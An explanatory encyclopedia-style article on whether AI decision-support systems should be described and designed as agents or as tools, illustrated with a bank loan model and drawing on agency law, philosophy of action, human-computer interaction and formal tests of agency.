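# Agents or tools: the dispute over how to describe and design AI for decision support

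## What "agent", "tool" and "decision support" mean

Decision support is the use of a computer system to inform a decision that a person or an institution formally makes. For example, a bank might consult a model before it lends, a doctor might get a list of likely diagnoses, or a benefits office might rank claims for closer checking. Such systems date from the 1960s, and their makers described them as aids for most of that time. Since about 2024, companies have increasingly sold them as agents, teammates or employees, and researchers in law, philosophy, computing and management disagree about whether that description is fair or harmful.

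Agential framing means describing or presenting a system as something that decides, acts and has aims of its own. Tool framing means describing or presenting it as an instrument whose user does the deciding and acting. Critics of agential framing argue that it overstates what the software can do and weakens accountability, the obligation to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Their opponents reply that some systems now do so much on their own that calling them tools is misleading.

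### One loan model, three designs

Suppose a bank has a statistical model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. The bank could put it to work in any of these ways:

| Design | What the system does | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Shows a default risk, say 8 per cent, beside the application | Reads the file, judges how much the figure should count, approves or refuses |
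| Recommendation | Shows "approve" or "refuse" with reasons, such as high debts or a short work history | Checks the reasons against the file, then accepts the recommendation or overrides it |
| Delegation | Gathers payslips and bank statements, decides routine applications, refers the rest | Decides the referred cases, looks over a sample of the others, changes the limits or stops the system if something is wrong |

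The same model, with the same rate of error, can be used in all three, but the officer's work differs. An officer who gets a score of 8 per cent still has to form a view before closing the case. With a recommendation, the answer may be on the screen before the officer has opened the file, and the officer can agree with one click. Under delegation, no person looks at a routine application before the applicant hears the result, although the bank still formally makes the decision.

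Even the verb "decides" in the last row is not neutral. A defender of tool framing would say that the bank decides, using a model and limits that its managers chose.

### Nature, name and design

People arguing about agents and tools often mix up three questions that can have different answers: what a system is, what people call it and how its makers built it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that many chatbots only match keywords to stored templates. A company can still call such a program an agent, so a customer may learn very little from the name about how the program works.

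Systems with the same ability can also be designed differently. A language model can write an itinerary for a week of school holidays. If engineers connect the same model to booking and payment services, it can also reserve the day camps and pay for them, so a mistake can cost money.

The same design can be called both an agent and a tool, as it is in American commercial law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for US states, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without review by an individual. The act's official commentary describes that program as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it, as the legal scholar DeMott notes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*.

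How people treat a system can differ from how they describe it. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, review findings that people say "please" to a machine, or hold back criticism of it, and afterwards describe it as an inanimate object. They also distinguish seeing a system as a teammate from actually working with it as a team, which they say depends on whether the joint result can still be divided into a human part and a machine part.

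Someone can believe that a system has real goals and still want the bank to label it a tool, because of how calling it an agent would affect staff. Someone else can think that talk of goals is nonsense and be happy to let the system decide on small loans.

### Four senses of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" most loosely. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A *rational* agent selects the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in. This definition doesn't require a mind, so a thermostat qualifies, and so at a stretch does a pocket calculator, which takes in "2 + 2 =" and displays "4". By this standard even the score design is an agent. It is also a tool. Desai and Riedl write that agents in computer science are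 instruments that extend what their users can do, so the two words are not opposites.

The newer term "AI agent" is narrower. It means software that pursues a set goal over several steps and can act on its surroundings, for instance by sending messages or moving money. Delegation is the only one of the three loan designs that fits this definition.

Philosophers usually have a more demanding concept in mind, intentional agency, which is the capacity to act on one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. On this standard view, alerting the burglar is still something the person did because it resulted from an intentional action, so a being that never does anything intentionally never acts.

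Whether software could count as an agent on the standard view depends on what it takes to have a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and he considers that description appropriate when the predictions succeed. Most defenders of the standard view also require internal states that actually represent the world. In 1982, Donald Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the required states, which excluded animals. His condition is harder to apply now that software writes fluent English. Other philosophers accept simpler kinds of agency that need no representations.

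Moral agency is the capacity that makes it right for others to hold someone responsible for what they do. Moral responsibility does not always coincide with intention. Hornsby (1998), in *Action*, notes that people can be responsible for an effect when nothing they did or failed to do was intentional, and gives negligence as an example. A loan officer who forgets to check a forged payslip does not intend to approve a fraudulent loan, but is still responsible for doing so. A dog that steals a sausage does intend to take it, but few people think the dog is morally responsible.

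In the legal sense, agency is a relationship in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, with the consent of both. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, when others would have charged $100 or $75. The boss never mentioned price, but the assistant interpreted the instruction reasonably, so the choice probably fell within the assistant's authority. If it did, the boss must reimburse the assistant.

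DeMott explains that a computer program cannot be an agent of this kind because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe duties. This has little to do with ability, since a child can act as an agent and can even bind a principal to a contract that the child could not have made alone. An "electronic agent" is instead classed with tools such as the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine. An employer may escape liability for a wrong that an employee commits on a private "frolic", but the user of a malfunctioning program has no equivalent defence, even if nobody could have anticipated the fault.

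An article in Communications of the ACM proposes changing this arrangement by treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of their principals, mainly to protect the people who use the programs and deal with them. Air Canada wanted nearly the reverse in a case that Desai and Riedl recount. After its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Treating the chatbot as a legal agent would have given the airline little protection anyway, since principals commonly have to honour promises their agents make with authority.

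An engineer can accept the sentence "The agent refused the loan" as a plain report of what happens in the delegation design. A follower of Dennett may accept it too, while a stricter philosopher will want to know what goes on inside the software. If the sentence means that the software deserves the blame for an unfair refusal, hardly anyone would call it true of present lending systems. Under American agency law as DeMott describes it, the sentence is false because the bank refused the loan and used software to do so.

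The same sentence is normally true in every sense when it is said of a human loan officer, which helps to explain why people switch between senses without noticing. O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency* that the intentional agents we think about are usually also persons or moral agents.

### Automation bias and human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer might confirm a system's recommendation to refuse a loan even though a payslip in the file contradicts the stated reason. Human oversight means monitoring a system and being able to correct, override or stop it. At some airports, face-recognition software compares a traveller with their documents and displays "match" or "mismatch", and a security officer approves or vetoes the result.

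Automation bias can make oversight ineffective even when it is formally in place. Cohen and colleagues cite the Patriot missile system, whose American operators failed to veto automated engagements that killed British and American pilots.

They also see limits to the human veto. Software already matches faces more accurately than people do in many circumstances, and a human check can make the combined result worse when decisions have to be fast. They argue for keeping a person in charge partly because of law (the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, requires oversight of high-risk systems) and partly because situations arise that no designer foresaw. After geese struck both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, for example, the pilots relied as little as possible on the cockpit's decision aids and landed by hand on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

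### From symbiosis to the "super-competent colleague"

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an early theorist of interactive computing, logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership as close as that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. Licklider wanted to think with a computer the way one thinks with a colleague "whose competence supplements your own". *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) started with a person's capability to understand and solve complex problems, and treated the computer as one means of raising it, alongside language, method and training. In one example, an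 architect designs a building on a large screen and learns that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the idea of AI as a teammate to Licklider and the idea of AI as a tool to Engelbart. Engelbart's successor today is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who advocates "supertools". This history is useful but too simple. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk", which is a job title rather than a name for a tool.

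According to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, the term "decision support system" first appeared in a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton. Ginzberg and Stohr's *Decision Support Systems* (1982) recounts early definitions, in which the system extended a manager's capabilities without replacing the manager's judgement. Ginzberg and Stohr reserved the term for situations where fully automating the decision is impossible or undesirable, which would exclude the routine cases under the bank's delegation design. By 1982, advertisers were already promoting products as decision support, and researchers could not agree on what qualified.

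Cohen and colleagues describe a progression from systems that mostly presented information, to systems that made recommendations from the 2000s onward, to AI that can execute decisions. The last step is the new one, since systems made recommendations long before the 2000s. In a study published in 1980, Steven Alter sorted 56 systems into seven types, from electronic file drawers to "suggestion models", which worked out a specific decision for a well-understood task. Twenty years earlier, Licklider had mentioned an air-defence system that suggested courses of action.

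Companies changed how they marketed AI software in 2024. Sierra, a software company, told customers that "applications help you do the work, agents get the work done for you", OpenAI spoke of a "super-competent colleague", and Amazon's cloud business adopted the textbook term "rational agents". Desai and Riedl, who collect these examples, warn that such language can trick people into thinking that software has conscious intent. The products have nonetheless become very capable. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the AI company Anthropic says that as of May its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase.

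## The case for treating decision support as a tool

People who want banks, hospitals and government offices to treat AI as a tool make at least four separate arguments. These concern what agency is, what makes a human life go well, which designs give users control, and the people and companies hidden by words like "collaborator". The argument about agency depends entirely on what AI is, and would fail if a system turned out to have intentions of its own. That discovery would also defeat one part of the argument about human flourishing, but would barely affect the arguments about design and hidden labour.

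### The argument from agency

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the most explicit version. It concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current AI agents:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
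3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to when the question is who deserves blame.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their output as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Language models are therefore not morally responsible for what they produce.

People have to answer for deceiving someone on purpose, but usually not for hurting someone during an epileptic seizure, because the movement expressed no commitment. A person's thoughts also mean something to that person, so someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer.

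The paper's title refers to how these models write. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then picks one, often partly at random. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3 for one applicant's file. Over ten runs it will refuse about three times. Only a random number differs in those three runs, so it would be odd to say that the system changed its mind about the applicant. Keshet extends the point to "reasoning" models, which may write out several solutions and keep the most frequent answer. On this view, they still select by statistics and don't recognise any of the reasons as reasons.

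*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) puts more weight on where a system's aims come from. It argues that acting requires an intention of one's own and a conscious decision that could have gone another way. An AI system gets its "intentions" from outside, and developers built in even the randomness in its answers. When the system fails to serve its purpose, its owners adjust it, as they would any other tool. The paper also claims that language models can only mimic the texts they learned from. That claim is harder to defend now, given what AI agents can do, but the argument about aims doesn't depend on it.

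However, this argument has its own problem, because an aim can come from outside and still belong to whoever has it. A new loan officer learns from the bank that defaults should stay below 5 per cent, and nobody concludes that the officer lacks that aim. People get hunger from evolution and many of their other aims from parents and teachers. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares the human feedback that companies use to train chatbots with the teaching of children and animals. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a reward for good outputs and adjusts itself to earn more. Wong says this would appear to give the system its own goals "in some sense", though he leaves open whether AI can act.

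Defenders of the argument can give up the claim about where an aim comes from and appeal instead to what happens to it afterwards. The loan officer can question whether the 5 per cent target is fair to people with irregular incomes, complain to a manager, refuse to apply it or resign, so keeping to the target is partly the officer's own doing. Keshet means ownership in this sense. Wong describes a biological version, found in theories that tie agency to life, in which an organism's goals are its own because reaching them helps to keep it alive. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, but a lending system loses nothing when it has a bad quarter.

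The reply is better than the original argument but harder to prove. A current language model can also object to the target, at length, and decline to apply it. Keshet would answer that the objection doesn't commit the model to anything, since the same model may insist on keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another. But that tests behaviour, and a model that held one position consistently would pass. Keshet's underlying claim is that the model's states mean nothing to the model, and a description of how software picks words cannot settle this. Keshet allows that meaningful thoughts could be physical processes, in which case a full cell-by-cell description of a human brain might not mention meaning either. The paper also describes models as learning by predicting existing text and sampling their own output only afterwards, which leaves out reinforcement learning,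 where models sample output during training too and learn from the reward.

None of this shows that language models have intentions. People readily see agency in triangles moving on a screen, so behaviour alone is weak evidence, and Keshet makes a similar point about the success of Dennett's intentional stance. Wong thinks people would stop calling a system an agent if it acted like one in every test but turned out to lack a suitable inner organisation. His doubts about ChatGPT rested partly on its poor scores in abstract puzzles and partly on how little anyone understood about how training produced its abilities. Newer models do much better on the puzzles, but better scores don't resolve the second doubt.

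The argument from agency is easy to accept for the bank's score design, because a formula that returns "8 per cent" has nothing resembling an aim. The argument shows at most that nobody has established that an AI agent built on a language model has the kind of thought that responsibility requires. Even if the argument fully succeeded, it would not make the agent a tool, since a dog that cannot be blamed for stealing food isn't a tool either.

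### The argument from human flourishing

Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that people should build and use AI systems as "intelligent tools", which they also call "intelligent instruments" in *Why AI Needs Aristotle*. They follow Aristotle in holding that people live well largely by using their own capacities to reason, cooperate and communicate. In their view, technology makes people's lives better when it helps them use those capacities, and worse when it systematically replaces valuable human effort in work, friendship, art or politics.

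Ober and Tasioulas take their slogan that AI systems are "intelligent tools, not colleagues" from Dennett, whom the Financial Times featured in a 2017 article on AI and robots. They add that AI systems are not friends, lovers or fellow citizens either. The slogan is notable because Dennett also developed the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

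If software marks a faint shadow on a scan and the doctor works out what it is, the doctor has made a diagnosis with help, but a doctor who signs whatever the software concludes no longer exercises much judgement, even if every conclusion is correct. This argument becomes more pressing as systems improve, because handing over the work becomes more tempting. It would also hold if the software were an agent in the fullest sense, since a brilliant junior colleague who made all the diagnoses would leave the doctor in the same position.

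Ober and Tasioulas apply the same thinking to government. They would welcome AI that could help very large numbers of citizens deliberate together, but they think it shouldn't do the deliberating for those citizens. They also propose a qualified right to a human decision, which would bar AI systems from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. Under the bank's delegation design, an applicant the system refused might then be able to appeal to a loan officer.

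Part of Ober and Tasioulas's argument depends on what AI is. They say that AI systems have only means-end intelligence, meaning that they can find ways to reach a goal but cannot ask whether it is worth pursuing. They also quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson's comparison of a soldier and a robot that both defuse bombs. The soldier has courage and the robot does not, because the robot feels no pain and has no fear of death. Ober and Tasioulas limit these claims to the AI of today and the near future, and they decline to say what might be possible later.

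Ober and Tasioulas think that if engineers built a machine with human-level reason, it would be wrong to use it as a tool. They do not want anyone to repeat with machines the mistake Aristotle made when he defended slavery by claiming that some people were by nature intelligent instruments. They conclude that nobody should try to build such a machine. On this version of the tool view, the better the evidence that a system reasons as people do, the less comfortable its users should be about treating it as a tool.

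Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She writes that AI can be described as a competitor that displaces people, a collaborator that works beside them as a near-equal, or a tool that serves goals they have set. She prefers to describe it as a tool because agency, as she defines it, requires forethought, intention and the ability to regulate and reflect on one's own conduct, and machines currently have none of these. She also cites the view that real collaboration requires partners of similar standing.

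Margaryan and Harari are partly arguing about different things. Harari worries that AI could take power away from people. That could happen if people simply let systems decide things, as the bank does when it delegates routine loans, even if the systems don't reflect on anything. Margaryan raises a similar worry when she warns people not to depend too heavily on tools. So even on her account, someone can rightly call AI a tool and still lose control.

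The argument from flourishing is also weaker for some decisions than for others. Ober and Tasioulas are happy for machines to take over work that is tedious, unpleasant or dangerous, and checking the thousandth routine loan application of the year may well be such work. The applicant's life matters too, and if the software is more accurate than the officer, letting the officer exercise judgement means that some people who should get a loan don't. There is still a good case for keeping people at work on decisions that call for judgement about what matters, such as whether a risky operation is worth it for a particular patient.

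### The argument from design

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman held a series of public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) asked designers to describe AI systems as "powerful tool-like appliances" rather than "intelligent autonomous teammates". Looking back on the debates a year later, Shneiderman (2021) still thought it dangerous to start from machine autonomy.

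He argues on practical grounds that designers should build tools. People are responsible for what they do with a system, so they have to be able to anticipate what it will do. They can do that best when the screen shows them the available actions and the results, and lets them reverse a choice. Designers who try to imitate a human partner tend to neglect such controls, along with things that computers do better than people.

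*Hitting the Books*, an extract from Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, describes a team that built a rescue robot. The robot sent its operators text messages describing what its camera picked up, although a photograph would have given them more information faster. Shneiderman contrasts this with the Bloomberg Terminal, a decision-support system for financial traders. It keeps many windows of data in fixed places, and a click in one window brings up related figures in the others. When he wrote, more than 300,000 people were using it, at $20,000 a year each.

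Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a design can be high on both. In a digital camera, for instance, software does much of the work and the photographer still gets the picture they wanted. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists the kinds of machine he recommends: supertools; "tele-bots", which people operate from a distance; "active appliances", such as washing machines and lifts, which run by themselves within narrow limits; and control centres, where staff watch over automated systems and step in when necessary.

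All three of the bank's designs can fit this scheme. The score is a small supertool. The delegation design could pass as an active appliance with a control centre if its limits are tight and staff can really intervene. So someone who follows Shneiderman can let software decide routine loans and still call it a tool, which many people who hear the slogan would not expect.

He has since applied the idea to chatbots in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), where he points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. He proposes letting people begin with a typed request and then showing them a panel of possible goals, tones and formats, with buttons, menus and sliders. People recognise an option more easily than they remember it, and they can explore freely if every choice is easy to undo. He expects that if the interface doesn't suggest a human-like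 agent, users will feel more capable, attempt more ambitious tasks and understand that they are responsible for the result. A similar panel for a loan officer might show how the risk estimate changes when an applicant's temporary job becomes permanent.

These gains are predictions, and Chirag Shah, a researcher who has criticised the phrase "human-AI collaboration", suggested to Shneiderman that someone hold a competition to build a search interface measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box. Shah also objected to calling AI "just a tool" and preferred "supertool". He thought "just a tool" was right about what AI is but understated the practical stakes, because a hammer doesn't change what its owner believes they know or make them less keen to learn.

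Other critics think the contrast between teammates and tools is confused. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports their complaint that tool advocates conflate a machine that is a teammate of humans with a machine that is like a human teammate. A sheepdog cooperates with a shepherd without resembling another shepherd. The example of the robot that sends text messages is an argument against machines that imitate people, but not against machines that cooperate with people as a sheepdog does. Shneiderman concedes part of this point. He doesn't mind users calling their computers teammates, but he objects when designers use the metaphor to guide their designs.

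Long tasks are a more serious problem. Ryen White, who studies search, argues that AI agents will spare users the work of breaking a big task into small ones. Many of Shneiderman's examples come from booking flights, hotels and restaurants, where the choices are few and familiar. A panel can show those choices in advance, but not the thousands of steps an agent might take in reviewing a bank's entire loan book. The rule in Shneiderman's 2021 essay that "computers are predictable" is also hard to satisfy in a task like that. He recommends activity logs modelled on aircraft flight recorders too, but a log mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

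Human control can also reduce accuracy. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* reports MIT research in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tells the magazine that AI is a powerful tool and that calling it a partner is a mistake. He thinks that AI has had too much influence on criminal sentencing and that some doctors have dismissed its advice too readily.

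Even so, much of the design argument still applies to very capable systems. Shneiderman supported it in 2021 with failures such as Google Flu Trends, which Google closed after its predictions went wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A model that predicted loan defaults perfectly would still not settle how much risk the bank should take, and someone at the bank would need a way to set that. The argument also depends little on whether the system is an agent. Managers want to see and correct the work of human assistants too, and a loan officer would have more reason to want a stop button if lending software had intentions of its own.

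### The argument from hidden labour and interests

By December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration". In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) argues that people should instead describe AI as a tool or an instrument. He thinks the phrase is well meant, because people use it to resist the idea that machines will simply replace workers. But collaborating means sharing in labour, he argues, and much of the skill in an AI system's output comes from people who wrote or labelled its training data. Calling the software a collaborator credits it with their work and obscures the relation between the customer and the companies that sell it.

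With an ordinary tool, Sarkar says, it is fairly clear who did what. The blacksmith made the chisel and the sculptor made the statue. AI also involves data labellers, who mark thousands of examples for a system to learn from. Sarkar cites reports that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling data for ChatGPT's toxic-text filters, and that many were left with lasting mental health problems. Radiologists, farmers and other skilled people also label data for systems meant to automate part of their jobs. Some developers who relied on such experts called them "lazy" or "corrupt".

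Sarkar compares all this to the automat, a twentieth-century American restaurant where customers put coins into a wall of machines and took out hot meals, while cooks and dishwashers worked behind the wall. Sarkar likewise describes human-AI collaboration as "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". Technology companies have reasons to hide the human work, because software that seems to work by magic impresses customers and investors like a business that seems able to grow without hiring.

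Describing AI systems as agents can also hide their owners' interests. Rehak says this language draws attention away from the companies and public authorities that build or buy the systems for their own purposes. Margaryan makes a related point about the fear of machines taking over, arguing that the power goes to the people who design and control the machines. The vendor of a loan officer's "AI teammate" may mostly want the bank to renew its contract, and the bank may have set the system to favour profitable loans over ones customers can comfortably repay. The officer might still assume that the system is set up to serve the officer's own goals.

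None of this depends on how able the system is. Sarkar also argues that language models lack understanding because they learn from text alone, but he expects that to change with better training. Even if it does, the Kenyan workers will still have earned less than $2 an hour. He says companies could do without labellers, for example by generating artificial data or letting a system practise against itself, where there is a good mathematical model of the subject or a clear score, as in a game. Text from the internet needs no labellers, but many of the people who wrote it never agreed to its use in training.

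The weak point of Sarkar's argument is the remedy. Calling software a "tool" can stop people from giving it credit it hasn't earned, but it doesn't lead them to credit anyone else. Few people who buy a hammer think about the steelworkers. Sarkar's own account of ordinary tools includes a maker and a user but leaves out the labellers. He accepts that a change of terminology won't solve the problem, and better pay and public acknowledgement would clearly do more for the labellers.

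The word also obscures more labour in some systems than in others. The bank's default model learns mainly from records of who repaid, which ordinary banking produces without large numbers of labellers. A language model that reads payslips and writes reasons for a refusal depends far more on the work of people whom neither the officer nor the applicant will ever hear about.

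## The case for calling some systems agents

People who call AI systems agents do so because they think acting requires less than defenders of the tool framing suppose. Few of them think the software has a mind, and many accept that it deserves no blame when something goes wrong and that its main goals come from its makers or users.

### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Floridi (2023) writes that language models "do not think, reason or understand", yet he regards them as a new kind of agent. A language model and a wave hitting a beach both make a difference to the world, but only the model's behaviour can improve with training. Floridi says people used to meet this sort of agency only in nature, or in the gods and spirits they believed in. He argues that engineers have now separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

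Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In January 2023, ChatGPT could not answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, but current models solve this riddle easily. Better answers don't refute him, since he claims that success doesn't require understanding, though he never says what a system would have to do to show that it understands. This gap need not weaken his case for agency, because if the systems did turn out to understand what they do, there would be more reason to call them agents.

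In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an artificial agent has to be interactive (it affects its surroundings and responds to them), autonomous (it can operate on its own initiative) and adaptive (it learns from earlier interactions). Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* explains these conditions with a self-driving car that changes its route around an obstacle without asking the driver. The bank's score responds to an applicant's data, but it doesn't learn from the result and does nothing until an officer opens a file. The delegation design could meet all three conditions if it learned from the cases it handled.

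On governance, Floridi expects people to become "shepherds of AI systems". Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his lectures, adds that he wants people to ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether AI really thinks. A bank manager who took this advice would set limits on lending software and watch its results, whether or not it understands debt. The software turns people down and its behaviour can change with training, which is reason enough for oversight. The advice is sensible, but Floridi doesn't say how many decisions a shepherd should look at or when to step in.

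### Agency as the best explanation

Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior, leads to a similar conclusion. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it falls in a curve, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches the heating on below 20°C" and "it tries to keep the room at 20°C" are about equally simple. The third example is a computer that plays a game. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, consists mostly of a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description.

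List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. Many people object that this puts agency in the eye of the beholder. List therefore changes the role of the stance. If treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, he takes that as evidence that it really is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On his account a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

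- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

The third condition is the easiest to test. Suppose the bank's delegation system asks an applicant for a second payslip, apparently because it "believes" that the applicant's income is irregular. Engineers could change only the part of the system that represents the income. If the system stops asking when the income looks steady, and keeps asking in similar cases where it looks irregular, the belief caused the request. The language model that approves an applicant in seven runs out of ten and refuses in the rest would do badly on this test, because a random number determines which answer it gives.

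List accepts the tool side's point that inconsistent answers from language models count against their having stable beliefs. But he cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a system which learns to predict text well may form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably track where places are and when events happened. This suggests something like beliefs, though it provides little evidence about desires. List doesn't claim that any current system has free will.

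Keshet sets a stricter standard for "free will" than List does, requiring thoughts that mean something to the thinker, so the two can disagree about whether a system has free will while agreeing about how it behaves. One difficulty with List's approach is that an explanation can look good because the alternatives are unavailable. Saying that AlphaGo wants to win is attractive partly because nobody can interpret the numbers inside it. If researchers learned to interpret them, AlphaGo might look more like the thermostat. List could reply that even if biologists one day describe the brain just as completely, people will still explain why someone votes or makes a promise by what that person wants.

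### Agency by degree

Other philosophers and computer scientists treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes it along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, ascribing goals to the system helps people predict or understand what it does. At a high level, the system works out what each option would lead to and how valuable that result would be.
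- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system starts acting without someone setting it off. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy.** This depends on how far the system affects the world without a person in between. It has none if a person must act on its output, a low level if it acts under supervision, and a high level if it acts successfully in the physical world without help or monitoring.
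- **Planning.** The system has learned that one step can be worth taking because it makes a later one possible. Longer plans score higher.
- **Intentionality.** The system has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. Dung assumes, as he admits controversially, that this doesn't require consciousness.

A system with no goal-directedness at all isn't an agent in Dung's view, whatever else it can do. On his definitions, the bank's three designs come out roughly like this:

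| Dimension | Score | Recommendation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: it returns a number, like a calculator | None, or minimal if a language model writes the reasons | Minimal: it keeps working towards a complete file when documents are missing |
| Autonomy | None: it runs when an officer opens a file | None, for the same reason | Minimal if it checks for new applications by itself; high only if it also learns new behaviour |
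| Efficacy | None: the officer acts on the figure | None: the officer has to accept the answer | Low: it sends out decisions while staff supervise |
| Planning | None | None | None if it follows a script; minimal or more if it has learned which steps help later ones |
| Intentionality | None | None | Doubtful: nobody has shown that it can reflect on its reasons |

On Dung's account, one system is more of an agent than another when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, the delegation design is more of an agent than either of the other two. When two systems each score higher on different dimensions, there is no overall ranking between them.

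The first two columns are almost the same, even though moving from a score to a recommendation changes the officer's work a great deal. An officer who accepts every recommendation without reading the file has in practice handed over the decision. Dung's efficacy dimension doesn't capture this, because the officer still has to click to accept. His scheme describes only the machine, so assessing oversight also requires knowing what the people around it do.

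*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially together. Three of them resemble Dung's goal-directedness, efficacy and planning, and Dung takes his definition of planning from the paper. The fourth is underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how. A researcher who reviews the literature with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Similarly, lending software has more room to choose its method when told to "keep defaults below 5 per cent" than when told to "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income".

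Both schemes make "agent" more informative, but neither sets a threshold above which a bank should treat a system differently. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) calls a robot vacuum cleaner an agent with a low profile across seven dimensions. It notes that people don't usually call a system an agent if it only predicts or classifies, which would exclude the bank's score. Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer can still put the cutoff almost anywhere between the vacuum cleaner and a human being.

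### Two formal tests

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. A "device" explanation of a system is a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation is a goal that the system pursues, with occasional mistakes. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each kind of explanation, averaging over all the rules and all the goals under consideration. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

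P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour on the agent explanations and D is the average on the device explanations.

Suppose a lending assistant can take any of four actions, such as requesting a document or referring the case, and an observer sees it make six choices. The assistant has one of 100 equally likely goals and picks the best action for its goal 90 per cent of the time. Each of the six choices is best for completing the file quickly and for no other goal. Then A, the probability of these six choices if the assistant is pursuing one of the 100 goals, is about 0.9⁶ ÷ 100, or 0.0053, since the other 99 goals add almost nothing.

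D depends on how varied the situations were. If all six were different, an observer who knows nothing about the device's rules can only give each action a 1 in 4 chance. D is then (1/4)⁶, or 0.00024, and the probability that the assistant is an agent is about 96 per cent. If the assistant instead met the same situation six times and did the same thing each time, the observer can learn the rule along the way. D then rises to 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9, or about 0.012, and the probability of agency falls to 31 per cent, even though the assistant again made the best choice every time.

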